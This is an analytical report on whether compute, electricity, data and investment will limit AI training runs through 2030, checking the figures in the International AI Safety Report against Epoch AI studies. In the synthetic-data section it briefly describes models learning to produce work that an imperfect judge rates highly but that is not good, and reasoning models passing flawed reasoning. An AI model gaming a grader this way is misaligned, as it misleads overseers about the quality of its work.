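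To calculate a limit from this, Sevilla and colleagues assumed a batch of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4's developers are rumoured to have used, and a slightly longer delay of 120 microseconds. With these values, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters. By the researchers' rules, it would have about 900 layers and train on 14 quadrillion tokens in some 230 million batches. Each batch would take at least a tenth of a second, and the whole run would use 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

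But a cluster of that size could not keep all the communication inside single servers. For 300 million H100s, they estimated a delay of about 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Their final range of 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP covers the uncertainty in these figures. It also assumes that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the model's size, an assumption they call speculative. Even the bottom of the range is 15 times the compute of the run projected for 2030, and at 4x a year the trend would take another two years to reach it.

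### Data movement between chips

Bengio's second source in the 2025 report for the limits on communication is a paper by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. They found a hard limit of about 10^31 FLOP for a three-month run, which is inside the range in the 2024 study. The two estimates are not independent, because Sevilla and colleagues took their approach and the 4.5-microsecond measurement from this paper. They also agree only because differences in their assumptions offset each other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume batches of only 4 million tokens, which lowers the limit, and models with only about 100 layers, which raises it. In their formula, the limit grows with the square of the batch size, so batches ten times as large would raise it 100-fold.

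They also identified a problem that begins much earlier. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each piece of data many times. That requires multiplying large matrices, roughly 900 numbers wide. Splitting a run among more chips gives each chip smaller matrices, and eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

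Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that, with most of the technology available in 2024, utilisation would start to fall at about 10^28 FLOP, a twentieth of the run projected for 2030. Specialised high-speed links between servers, already on sale in 2024, would raise this threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. The threshold would be lower for mixture-of-experts models unless they also allowed larger batches.

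A shortage of bandwidth makes a run more expensive but does not rule it out. In the cases the paper describes, utilisation falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips therefore still do about five times as much work, whereas adding chips at the latency wall gets no more work done.

Bengio's range in the 2025 report, 10,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's compute, does not match the main results of either study. The latency wall is between 150,000 and 5 million times GPT-4. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's hard limit is about 500,000 times, and utilisation starts to fall at about 500 times. The projected run of 10,000 times GPT-4 would therefore stay well below both hard limits, but with ordinary links between servers it would waste much of its chips' capacity.

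Chipmakers have since adopted one of the remedies, connecting more chips at high speed. Both studies based their estimates largely on servers with eight chips. Nvidia now links 72 in one rack, and Huawei links 384 across 16 racks. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections could raise the limit by a factor of 100 at most. Going further would require much larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, and researchers know little about how well such models would perform.

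Training compute is also approaching the threshold more slowly than they expected. In 2024 they thought runs would reach 10^28 FLOP in about three years. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9 × 10^26 FLOP, a little under a tenth of that, so even if training compute grows 4x a year, the largest run would not reach 10^28 FLOP before mid-2028.

Bengio and colleagues left these limits out of the 2026 report's detailed discussion. This makes little difference for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, provided that developers use fast connections. It matters more for their projection of a 3,000x increase, which would mean a run of 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP counting from Grok 4. That is half of the lowest estimate for the latency wall, and past the point where chips would begin to sit idle even with the specialised links of 2024.

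## Electricity forecasts and data centre construction

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI expected electricity to limit training runs before chips did, so the reports' conclusions about scaling depend heavily on estimates of available power. Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Estimates for a training run are in gigawatts because the developer needs all that power at once. Estimates for whole countries are usually in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

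### The power a run in 2030 would need

The 2024 calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 GPUs. One H100 draws up to 700 watts. Adding its share of the other processors, the network, the cooling and the power distribution brings the peak to about 1,700 watts, so the whole cluster needed 27 MW, which is the average consumption of about 23,000 American households.

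The run took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run projected for 2030 would take 2 × 10^29, or 5,000 times as much. Epoch AI expected power to grow far less than that:

- **Better chips:** operations per unit of energy had improved by 1.28x a year since 2010, which would make chips about four times as efficient by 2030.
- **Lower precision:** chips do about twice as many operations with the same power if developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.
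- **Longer runs:** training time had grown by 20% a year, which would triple it by 2030 and spread the work over more days.

Multiplied together, these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

The assumption about longer training runs is the most doubtful. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days to train, so a run three times as long would last about seven months. Outside estimates are that the largest runs of 2026 last three to four months. A 100-day run in 2030 would need about 12 GW to do the same amount of computation, and a 72-day run would need about 17 GW.

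### Supply on one campus and across linked sites

Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, though two utilities were challenging it, arguing that it let the company avoid its share of the grid's costs. The press had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were considering a campus of up to 5 GW. Few power stations could supply that much directly. Only about 27 in the United States exceeded 2.5 GW, long-term contracts had probably committed much of their output, and the newest ones above 3 GW had taken around five years to build.

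A bigger campus would have to draw on the regional grid. Northern Virginia, the largest US data centre hub, had about 5 GW of power for nearly 300 data centres and might have 10 GW by 2030. The training run projected for 2030 would therefore be slightly too large for one campus. A developer with 5 GW could still finish it, but only by training for more than 300 days, longer than the nine months Epoch AI considers worthwhile.

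Developers could get more power by linking sites in different regions. American data centres had a total capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030. Sevilla and colleagues expected ordinary uses, such as websites and cloud storage, to need 60 GW. That left 30 GW for AI, ten times AI's capacity at the end of 2023. If a single training run got 26% of that power, the same share the study assumed for chips, it would have 8 GW.

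The 30 GW is the difference between two large forecasts, so it changes greatly with the assumed growth rate. Growth of 10% a year would leave only 11 GW for AI and 3 GW for the run, while growth of 30% would leave 133 GW and 35 GW. This sensitivity is a major reason the final range for linked sites, 2 to 45 GW, is so wide.

Developers could pay for more power stations, since Epoch AI expected power to cost only about 40% as much as the chips that use it, but time is a bigger problem than money. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but new transmission lines typically take about ten, and new power plants had recently waited an average of five years to connect to the American grid. Transformers could take another two years to arrive. The United States has built quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, but Sevilla and colleagues assumed no more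 supply than utilities and analysts were already forecasting.

### Power in the three editions

The Interim report warned of strain on electricity grids but did not estimate how much power a training run would need in 2030. Its growth rates imply a figure close to Epoch AI's. The report put growth in the energy used for training at 3x a year. If training runs also become 20% longer each year, the power they need grows 2.5x a year. Six years of growth at that rate would raise the power needed for a training run from Llama's 27 MW to 6.6 GW.

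The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 GW. Epoch AI had given that range for the power that one campus could get, and had calculated that the run itself would need 6 GW. The report seems to have used the estimate of supply as an estimate of demand, so its readers could not see that the projected run might need more power than one campus could get.

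The 2026 report's range of 4 to 16 GW is an estimate of demand from *Scaling Intelligence*, a 2025 white paper that Josh You and David Owen of Epoch AI wrote with the Electric Power Research Institute. They found that the power used by the largest training runs had grown 2.2x a year and now exceeded 100 MW. They projected that it would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year, which they calculated by dividing growth in compute (4x to 5x a year) by improvements in energy efficiency and by growth in training time, which they expected to slow to between 10% and 20% a year. At those rates, 100 MW would grow to about 4 GW or 15 GW in a little under five years.

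The forecast of electricity demand rose much less between the two editions than their ranges suggest, because the 2025 report gave a figure for supply. The midpoint of the newer range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 8 GW, a third more than the 6 GW calculated in 2024. Slower growth in training time would be enough to explain the difference.

Epoch AI did not model supply limits in detail for this forecast, and cautioned that so much growth might not be feasible, especially at the upper end. The figure of about 10 GW for American supply is a separate judgement by Bengio and colleagues. The middle 80% of the forecast runs from 4 to 16 GW. If the forecast is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-three chance that a run on the current trend would need more than 10 GW. That is consistent with saying that energy will likely not prevent scaling, but the risk that it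 will is substantial.

### Training one model at several sites

A 10 GW supply would be easier to find if developers could divide it among sites. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which every site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. Each site computes how its part of the batch would adjust the weights, and the sites combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. They need to communicate only once per batch, whereas chips that share the work of a single layer must exchange results in every layer.

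The time for each exchange is roughly:

exchange time = signal travel time + size of the adjustments ÷ bandwidth

Signals in optical fibre take 5 microseconds per kilometre, so even a network thousands of kilometres long delays them by only hundredths of a second. Bandwidth is harder to provide. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that a high-end switch carrying 51.2 terabits per second would take about five seconds to exchange the adjustments for a model with 16 trillion parameters. At that speed, a developer could complete a run of only about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 300 days. But data centres can install many switches, and Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second by 2030, which would allow runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

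Sevilla and Troynikov designed a network of this kind in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025). They chose 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each one. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect the sites, which would have over 10 GW of power in total. One of the stations, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs just when local demand peaks.

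The test case was a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the sites would combine their adjustments about 1.8 million times, once every 4.8 seconds. Links of 6 petabits per second would complete each exchange in about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, the run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

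The result depends on the batch size. Sevilla and Troynikov extrapolated the figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research on smaller training runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million. With batches of 63 million tokens, the sites would have to exchange adjustments about every 0.27 seconds, which could lengthen training by up to 80%. Faster links would shorten each 0.22-second exchange, since the signals' travel time accounts for only 0.024 seconds of it. Developers could also let the chips keep computing during part of each exchange.

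Companies have already distributed training on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are easier to spread out than pre-training, so the move towards post-training should help. But long links add points of failure, and the developer would need permits in many places. Sevilla and Troynikov also doubt that their 23 stations would have that much power available. They expect companies to build the largest single sites they can and to link them for runs above 10 GW.

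These plans require dedicated fibre. Training over the ordinary internet is much harder, because a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, a hundred-millionth of the bandwidth in the 23-site design. Such training is growing around 20x a year, according to Epoch AI's *how far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, but the developers who use it are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

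With the best chips of 2025 running at 30% utilisation, the 10 GW network in the 23-site design would complete about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The reports project a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is four times as much. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has been improving by 40% a year. At that rate, they would be almost four times as efficient after four years, and 10 GW would be just about enough for the projected run.

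A 10 GW supply would not be enough for the 2026 report's projection of a 3,000-fold increase in training compute, if measured from Grok 4. Even with chips four times as efficient and a nine-month run, 10 GW would provide only about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, a third of the compute required. The developer would need almost 30 GW. Bengio and colleagues' judgement about energy is therefore reasonable for the 10,000x projection, but 10 GW does not support growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 until 2030.

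### Forecasts of total electricity use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published *Energy and AI* in April 2025. The report found that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected that their consumption would more than double by 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A successor study followed in April 2026, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centre consumption will grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand.

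*The IEA Weighs in*, by a reviewer of the 2025 study, notes that the projection for 2030 had hardly changed from the previous year's 945 TWh. Investment had boomed since then, but the IEA found that shortages of chips and energy equipment made faster growth less likely in the near term. It sees more room for growth after 2030, once suppliers have expanded. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the main scenarios in the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* were close to those of 2025, despite an energy crisis caused by conflict around the Strait of Hormuz.

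The IEA expects the electricity consumption of data centres specialised for AI to triple between 2025 and 2030. If other data centres use no less than they do now, AI data centres can use at most about 700 TWh in 2030, or 80 GW on average. A 10 GW training run would then use at least an eighth of the power of all the world's AI data centres while it lasted. OpenAI used about the same share of AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025.

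The United States faces a larger increase relative to its grid. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects expert predictions. The survey's median forecast was that training and running AI systems alone would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

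The table gives these forecasts as average power. The figures for the two American percentages use the 2023 average for total US generation, 477 GW, so they will be slightly low if generation grows.

| Forecast | Covers | Share or amount | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres worldwide, 2030 | 950 TWh | 108 GW |
| Berkeley Lab | All US data centres, 2028 | 6.7% to 12% | 32 to 57 GW |
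| Forecasting Research Institute | AI in the US, end of 2030 | 7.4% | 35 GW |

The survey's figure is reasonably consistent with the white paper by You and Owen, in which Epoch AI found it plausible that AI data centres would have more than 50 GW of capacity in the United States by 2030, and more than 100 GW worldwide. Capacity is the most power the sites can draw, and few run at full power all the time. An average draw of 35 GW would be 70% of a 50 GW capacity.

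A 10 GW run would take more than a quarter of those 35 GW. The forecasts therefore suggest that the country will have enough electricity for such a run, but that one developer would need an unusually large share of it. These are forecasts of consumption, so suppliers might provide more if developers wanted more power than forecasters expect and could pay for it.

Bengio and colleagues still used a 2024 IEA projection for AI's worldwide electricity use, which put consumption in 2026 at about that of Austria or Finland. Their report came out after 2026 had begun, when the IEA's projection for 2030 had been available for ten months.

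### Data centres and their power supply by late 2026

In November 2026, the AIAIAI.FYI map, based on Epoch AI data, showed 96 of the largest AI sites, with 76 operating and 20 under construction. Fewer than 100 dedicated AI projects need a combined 50 GW, about as much as the United Kingdom at peak demand, according to a Chinese news report on the *World Energy Outlook*, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). The IEA uses satellite images to follow construction at 93 AI sites and found that capacity had grown tenfold in two years. The 50 GW averages just over half a gigawatt per project, so a 10 GW training run would need as much power as almost 20 average projects.

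One of the largest sites is SpaceX's Colossus campus in Memphis. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), citing Epoch AI, put it at 1.29 GW in September 2026, counting only the computing equipment. A site of that size would have to grow about 1.6x a year to reach 10 GW by the end of 2030. Sites can grow more slowly than the power used by the largest training runs, which grows 2.2x a year, because no developer is known to have given a whole site of this size to one run.

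SpaceX has had to find much of the power itself. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that its AI division was building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring a total of 1.44 million chips fully online. In 2025, Sevilla and Troynikov knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. In late November 2026, Elon Musk announced a grid connection that would give the Colossus 2 data centre almost 1 GW more. The local utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had not confirmed the amount, and its last approval on record was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

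Other developers build their own generation because they cannot wait for the grid. Sevilla and Troynikov found that utilities take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 MW. At that pace, a developer that applied in December 2026 would get an answer in mid-2031. A developer planning a training run in 2030 therefore needs a site that is already well advanced in the queue, a faster way to connect, or its own power generation.

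Flexible demand might be a faster way to get power. Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the existing American grid could supply 76 GW to new data centres if they reduced their consumption for about 22 hours a year. That is several times what the largest training run would need, and a run can slow down for a few hours with little loss. But the estimate covers the whole country, and a developer could use only the capacity near its own sites.

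On-site gas turbines are the more common solution. The IEA expects them to supply 15 to 27 GW to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. By April 2026, about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers could not keep up, so the agency thinks on-site gas may not be faster than a grid connection.

The IEA calculates that a data centre generating its own power from gas alone needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to get a reliable supply. A 10 GW site would need 13 to 17 GW of generators, which is comparable with the low end of the IEA's forecast for all data centres. AI data centres are also difficult to supply because their demand can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. Developers are adding batteries to absorb these swings, and the IEA expects data centres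 to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

Local opposition could delay sites further. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. According to a Pew survey, the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% by the summer. AIAIAI.FYI lists only eight projects that residents or courts had contested, blocked or delayed to the point of cancellation, but the list is not exhaustive. Developers who face opposition at one site may also move to another, though each move takes time.

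Much may depend on local decisions, such as the county vote on SpaceX's proposed Colossus 3 campus in Cochise County, Arizona. The company has asked for up to 6 GW, which is what Sevilla and colleagues calculated for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It says the project would involve $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, and gas turbines may supply power until those are ready, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The vote is due on 9 December 2026, but the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay it. If the county approves the campus on that date, SpaceX will have about four years to build it to full size by the end of 2030.

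## Estimates of how much training data exists

A developer without enough text can still train a larger model on the text it has, though it gains less from the extra compute, whereas without enough chips or electricity it cannot carry out the run at all. The best-known estimates of the text supply come from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), who reached a very different answer when they revised the paper in 2024.

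### Counting public text

For the 2022 version, the researchers found that about half of the data in developers' training sets was web text that had passed a quality filter, and the rest was mostly books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated how much text exists in digitised books, public code and papers, and assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset. That gave 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or about 11 trillion tokens. The largest training set already held 2 trillion words, and training sets were doubling in size every 16 months. Epoch (now Epoch AI) projected a median date of 2024 for using up the high-quality text.

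The 2024 version of "Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates the size of the whole indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. It measures how often certain words occur in a large sample of web pages, then looks up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in 1,000 and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median estimate from 100 such words was also 250 billion pages (with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion), or about 510 trillion tokens.

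Developers discard most web text as low quality, so Villalobos and colleagues kept only 10% to 40% of this raw stock. They then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. They estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, attributes the thirtyfold increase in the estimate since 2022 to two findings by other researchers. The first was that carefully filtered web pages train models better than hand-picked collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. The second was that repeating text during training does little harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Almost none of the increase came from new writing.

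A weakness of the new method is that Google's index has not grown steadily over the past decade, although the number of internet users has. Old pages may be disappearing as fast as new ones arrive, or Google may be capping the index to save money, in which case the estimate partly reflects Google's policy.

The researchers estimated when the stock would run out by averaging two forecasts of training set size, one based on the past trend and one on expected growth in compute. The median date was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

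### From tokens to compute

At Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens then gives:

compute ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

| Supply of tokens | Largest run at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion (high-quality text, 2022 estimate) | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 300 trillion (effective stock of text, 2024 estimate) | 3 × 10^28 FLOP |
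| 800 trillion | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 2,200 trillion | 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP |

A training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute (2 × 10^29 FLOP) would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web contains before filtering.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of physical limits added images, video and audio to the text to reach its range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (a quadrillion is 1,000 trillion). For those token counts, the formula gives 5 × 10^28 and 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, which are lower than the published 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32. Elsewhere, the study gives a range of 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, which reproduces the published FLOP range. The first token range is probably a rounded version of the second.

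The 800 trillion tokens are near the bottom of that range. If the estimate is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the supply has about a one-in-five chance of being too small for the run. For the 2026 report's 3,000-fold increase, measured from Grok 4, the chance is about two in five. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, summarizes the study as finding that data "will not be a binding constraint", which is more confident than these numbers justify.

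A developer short of data could still do the run if it chose to "undertrain", using more parameters and fewer tokens than the ideal. With only 300 trillion tokens, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with 2.7 times the ideal number of parameters on 37% of the ideal amount of data. If both exponents in the scaling law are a third, the part of the loss that scale can reduce would end up about 6% higher than with enough data, which is equivalent to losing a little over a quarter of the compute. For a run of 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP with the same 300 trillion tokens, the equivalent loss of compute would be about 70%.

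In a similar calculation, Villalobos and colleagues found that undertraining could keep models improving for three to six years after the text ran out, though more and more slowly. Both calculations extend the scaling law far beyond the training runs researchers have tested.

Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers "overtrain", using more data and fewer parameters than the ideal. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about 11 times the ideal ratio. If the largest models used five times the ideal ratio, they would need 2.2 times as much data for the same compute and would run out of text about a year earlier, at around 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

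### The judgements in the three editions

The Interim report warned in May 2024 that data "may limit rapid scaling". Soon afterwards, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the available text thirtyfold, and by January 2025 Epoch AI had counted other kinds of data as well. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 concluded that there was likely enough pre-training data until 2030. The new estimates support this change, provided that images and video are counted.

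Bengio also wrote that multimodal data, which combines text with images, sound or video, could support training runs with 1,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's compute, and that this would take roughly ten times the data. The tenfold estimate is too low. Compute grows with the square of the data, so ten times the data supports only 100 times the compute. Even the smallest of those runs would need about 32 times the data.

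In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues again expect no hard limit from data before 2030, and they consider exponential growth in data technically feasible until around then. They say developers can improve the supply with multimodal and synthetic (machine-generated) data, but they list the supply after 2030 as a gap in the evidence.

Their technical supplement puts the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and says models are already approaching this limit. They cite the 2024 version of Villalobos and colleagues' paper, but the number matches the 2022 version. The adjustments in the 2024 version leave roughly 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens of good text, before counting repeated training on the same text.

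Training sets had also passed the supposed limit of 10 trillion tokens two years earlier, when Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its 2025 Qwen3 models, though some of that was synthetic. If 10 trillion tokens were the limit, the largest run at the ideal ratio would be only slightly larger than GPT-4's. The supplement therefore makes text look much scarcer than the cited paper does.

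The supplement's range for images also looks wrong. A text version of the report gives it as 10^4 to 10^15 tokens, but at 30 tokens per image, 10^4 tokens would be only a few hundred images. The lower figure was probably meant to be 10^14, and the error may have been introduced when the document was converted. The supplement cites LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion captioned images. At the same rate, those images come to less than 2 × 10^11 tokens, so the dataset alone cannot support even the lower end of the corrected range.

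### Repeating the same text

The simplest way to ease a shortage of training data is to reuse it. Until recently, developers usually trained a language model on each piece of text only once. The Interim report cites experiments in which training on a dataset four times worked about as well as training once on four times as much data, with smaller benefits from further repetition.

But the estimates already allow for repeated text. It is included in the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI assumes ten passes over the data at the top of its range for 2030. Developers may already have gained some of the benefit by repeating their best sources. Filtering also limits what repetition can add, because a developer that keeps only the best tenth of the web has to repeat it more often to fill the same training run.

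### Images and video

Estimates of how much training data images and video add depend on how many tokens each image is counted as. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The Chameleon model turns each image into 1,024 tokens, while more efficient methods need the equivalent of about 22 text tokens. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, the total is 440 trillion tokens. At 1,024, it would be about 20 quadrillion, although the images and video would contain no more information.

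Epoch AI used the lower rate for its central estimate and concluded that images and video might each add as much as text, allowing runs ten times as large as text alone would allow. Its own figures imply a smaller gain, because adding 440 trillion tokens to 500 trillion of text nearly doubles the supply, which allows runs about 3.5 times as large.

Villalobos and colleagues also found that images and video are comparable in size to web text, but concluded that this would not prevent a shortage. That conclusion holds in the long run, because the ideal amount of data doubles every year when compute grows 4x a year, so doubling the supply postpones the shortage by only a year. However, a one-year delay matters a great deal for a forecast that ends in 2030.

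It is less certain that pictures can replace text. Training on one kind of data sometimes improves a model's performance on another. In one study that the Interim report cites, adding computer code to the training data improved performance on ordinary language as much as doubling the language data would have. Other researchers have found that training on speech and text together can work better than training on either alone. There is little research on whether video improves a model's reasoning or writing, and a frame of video usually conveys less information than a paragraph of text. Scientific instruments and sensors produce far more data than the web, but most of it is repetitive or noisy.

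### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can easily produce enough text for training. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 45 trillion tokens a year, three times the size of Llama 3's training set. But a model trained on another model's output can inherit that model's mistakes and omissions.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on text the first had written, and repeated this for several generations. The models lost rare content first, and later ones produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this "model collapse."

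When models train on text generated by other models, chance alone is enough to make rare facts start disappearing. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions a rare fact, a sample of 10,000 generated sentences has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the fact or pass it on. Over many generations, more rare facts disappear this way, and each model's errors also accumulate.

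The experiment is a harsh test because each generation's output replaced most or all of the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data, the models deteriorated only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if developers add each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow with every generation, but accumulating it keeps the error below about 1.6 times its initial value.

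Developers have no reason to discard their human text, so model collapse is unlikely to stop them from using synthetic data. But avoiding collapse does not necessarily mean that synthetic data will improve a model. To replace the missing hundreds of trillions of tokens, synthetic text would have to teach a model things it could not have learned from the human text it already had.

### Why mathematics and code are different

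Synthetic data can improve a model in mathematics and programming, because developers can check the model's output without relying on the model. If a model solves a hard problem once in ten tries on average, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries. A program can compare the answers with the known solution, or run the code against tests, and keep the correct attempts. Training on those attempts makes the model more reliable, because the check adds information that the model did not have.

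The check has to be independent of the model. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), compiling or running code tracks whether it is correct, but a model's approval of its own code does not. Essays and business plans have no equivalent of running the code. In medical research, a check may exist but take months or years of experiments, as Bengio points out in the 2025 report.

Epoch AI was more hopeful about such fields, because judging work is often easier than producing it. A reviewer can assess a research paper they could not have written, and a model might do the same. Researchers are testing whether separate "verifier" models can do this, but Bengio and colleagues described the approach in 2026 as largely theoretical. An imperfect judge also limits the method, since a model can learn to produce work that the judge rates highly but that isn't good.

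Generating good synthetic data also takes compute. Epoch AI considered a developer that uses one model to write the training data for another with ten times its training compute. At the ideal ratio of data to parameters, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.2, or about 19, operations per token for each parameter of the old model. The old model uses two operations per parameter to write a token, or 20 if it reasons at ten times the usual length to improve the quality. Generating the higher-quality data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it. This doubles the total, which is equivalent to six months of growth at 4x a year. No developer is known to have generated the data for an entire frontier pre-training run this way.

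### Whether data has slowed pre-training so far

Leading developers rarely disclose the size of their training sets, so most of the evidence is indirect. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 55 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the effective stock. Overtraining at five times that ratio would raise the requirement to about 120 trillion. If compute then grows 4x a year, the largest run would exhaust the effective stock in the second half of 2029, or in early 2028 with overtraining. Developers have probably not run out of public text yet, although they may have run short of the best of it.

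The recent fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss also suggests that a lack of data was not limiting the company's progress. But OpenAI measured that loss on code, for which synthetic data works unusually well, so the result is weak evidence about whether good prose is in short supply.

Better data selection has helped too. Villalobos and colleagues did not expect much from it because the gains in early studies were modest. But in later experiments limited to small models, Patel and Han attributed most of the progress they measured to better data.

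Meanwhile, website owners have been restricting AI developers' access to some of their text. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that in a single year, site owners had barred AI crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, and from more than a quarter of the text from its most important sources. Losing a quarter of all text would reduce the compute of the largest training run at the ideal ratio by 44%, or about five months of growth at 4x a year.

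Crawlers can ignore restrictions on crawling, and companies can pay for access. OpenAI has signed agreements with publishers including Stack Overflow, The Atlantic and Vox Media. Epoch AI therefore expected copyright to affect the quality of the data supply more than its size. Private messages and closed social networks hold roughly another two quadrillion tokens, but using this data would gravely violate people's privacy, and rival companies control it.

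The biggest change since 2024 is that developers now generate much of their most valuable training data themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that companies trained recent reasoning models on millions of model-generated chains of reasoning. They write that each step could be verified, which overstates how strict the checks were. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models they cite, was rewarded mainly for correct final answers, so flawed reasoning could pass if it led to the right answer.

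Reinforcement learning uses compute without using up web text, but devoting half of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run to it would reduce the text needed for pre-training by only 30%, to about 580 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of problems that are hard enough to teach the model something and come with a reliable way to check the answers.

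## Company accounts and spending plans as evidence on investment

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would require funding as well as enough chips, power and data. Every edition of the International AI Safety Report treats continued investment as a condition for rapid scaling, but none forecasts how much companies will invest.

### Ability and willingness to pay

In the Interim report, Bengio wrote that large technology companies had enough cash to fund training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones, but that larger increases might be harder to finance. He expected the money to come in rounds. If current investments produced much better models, investors might gain the confidence to fund the next round. A thousandfold increase over Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP would give 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a quarter of the size of the run that the 2025 report projected for 2030.

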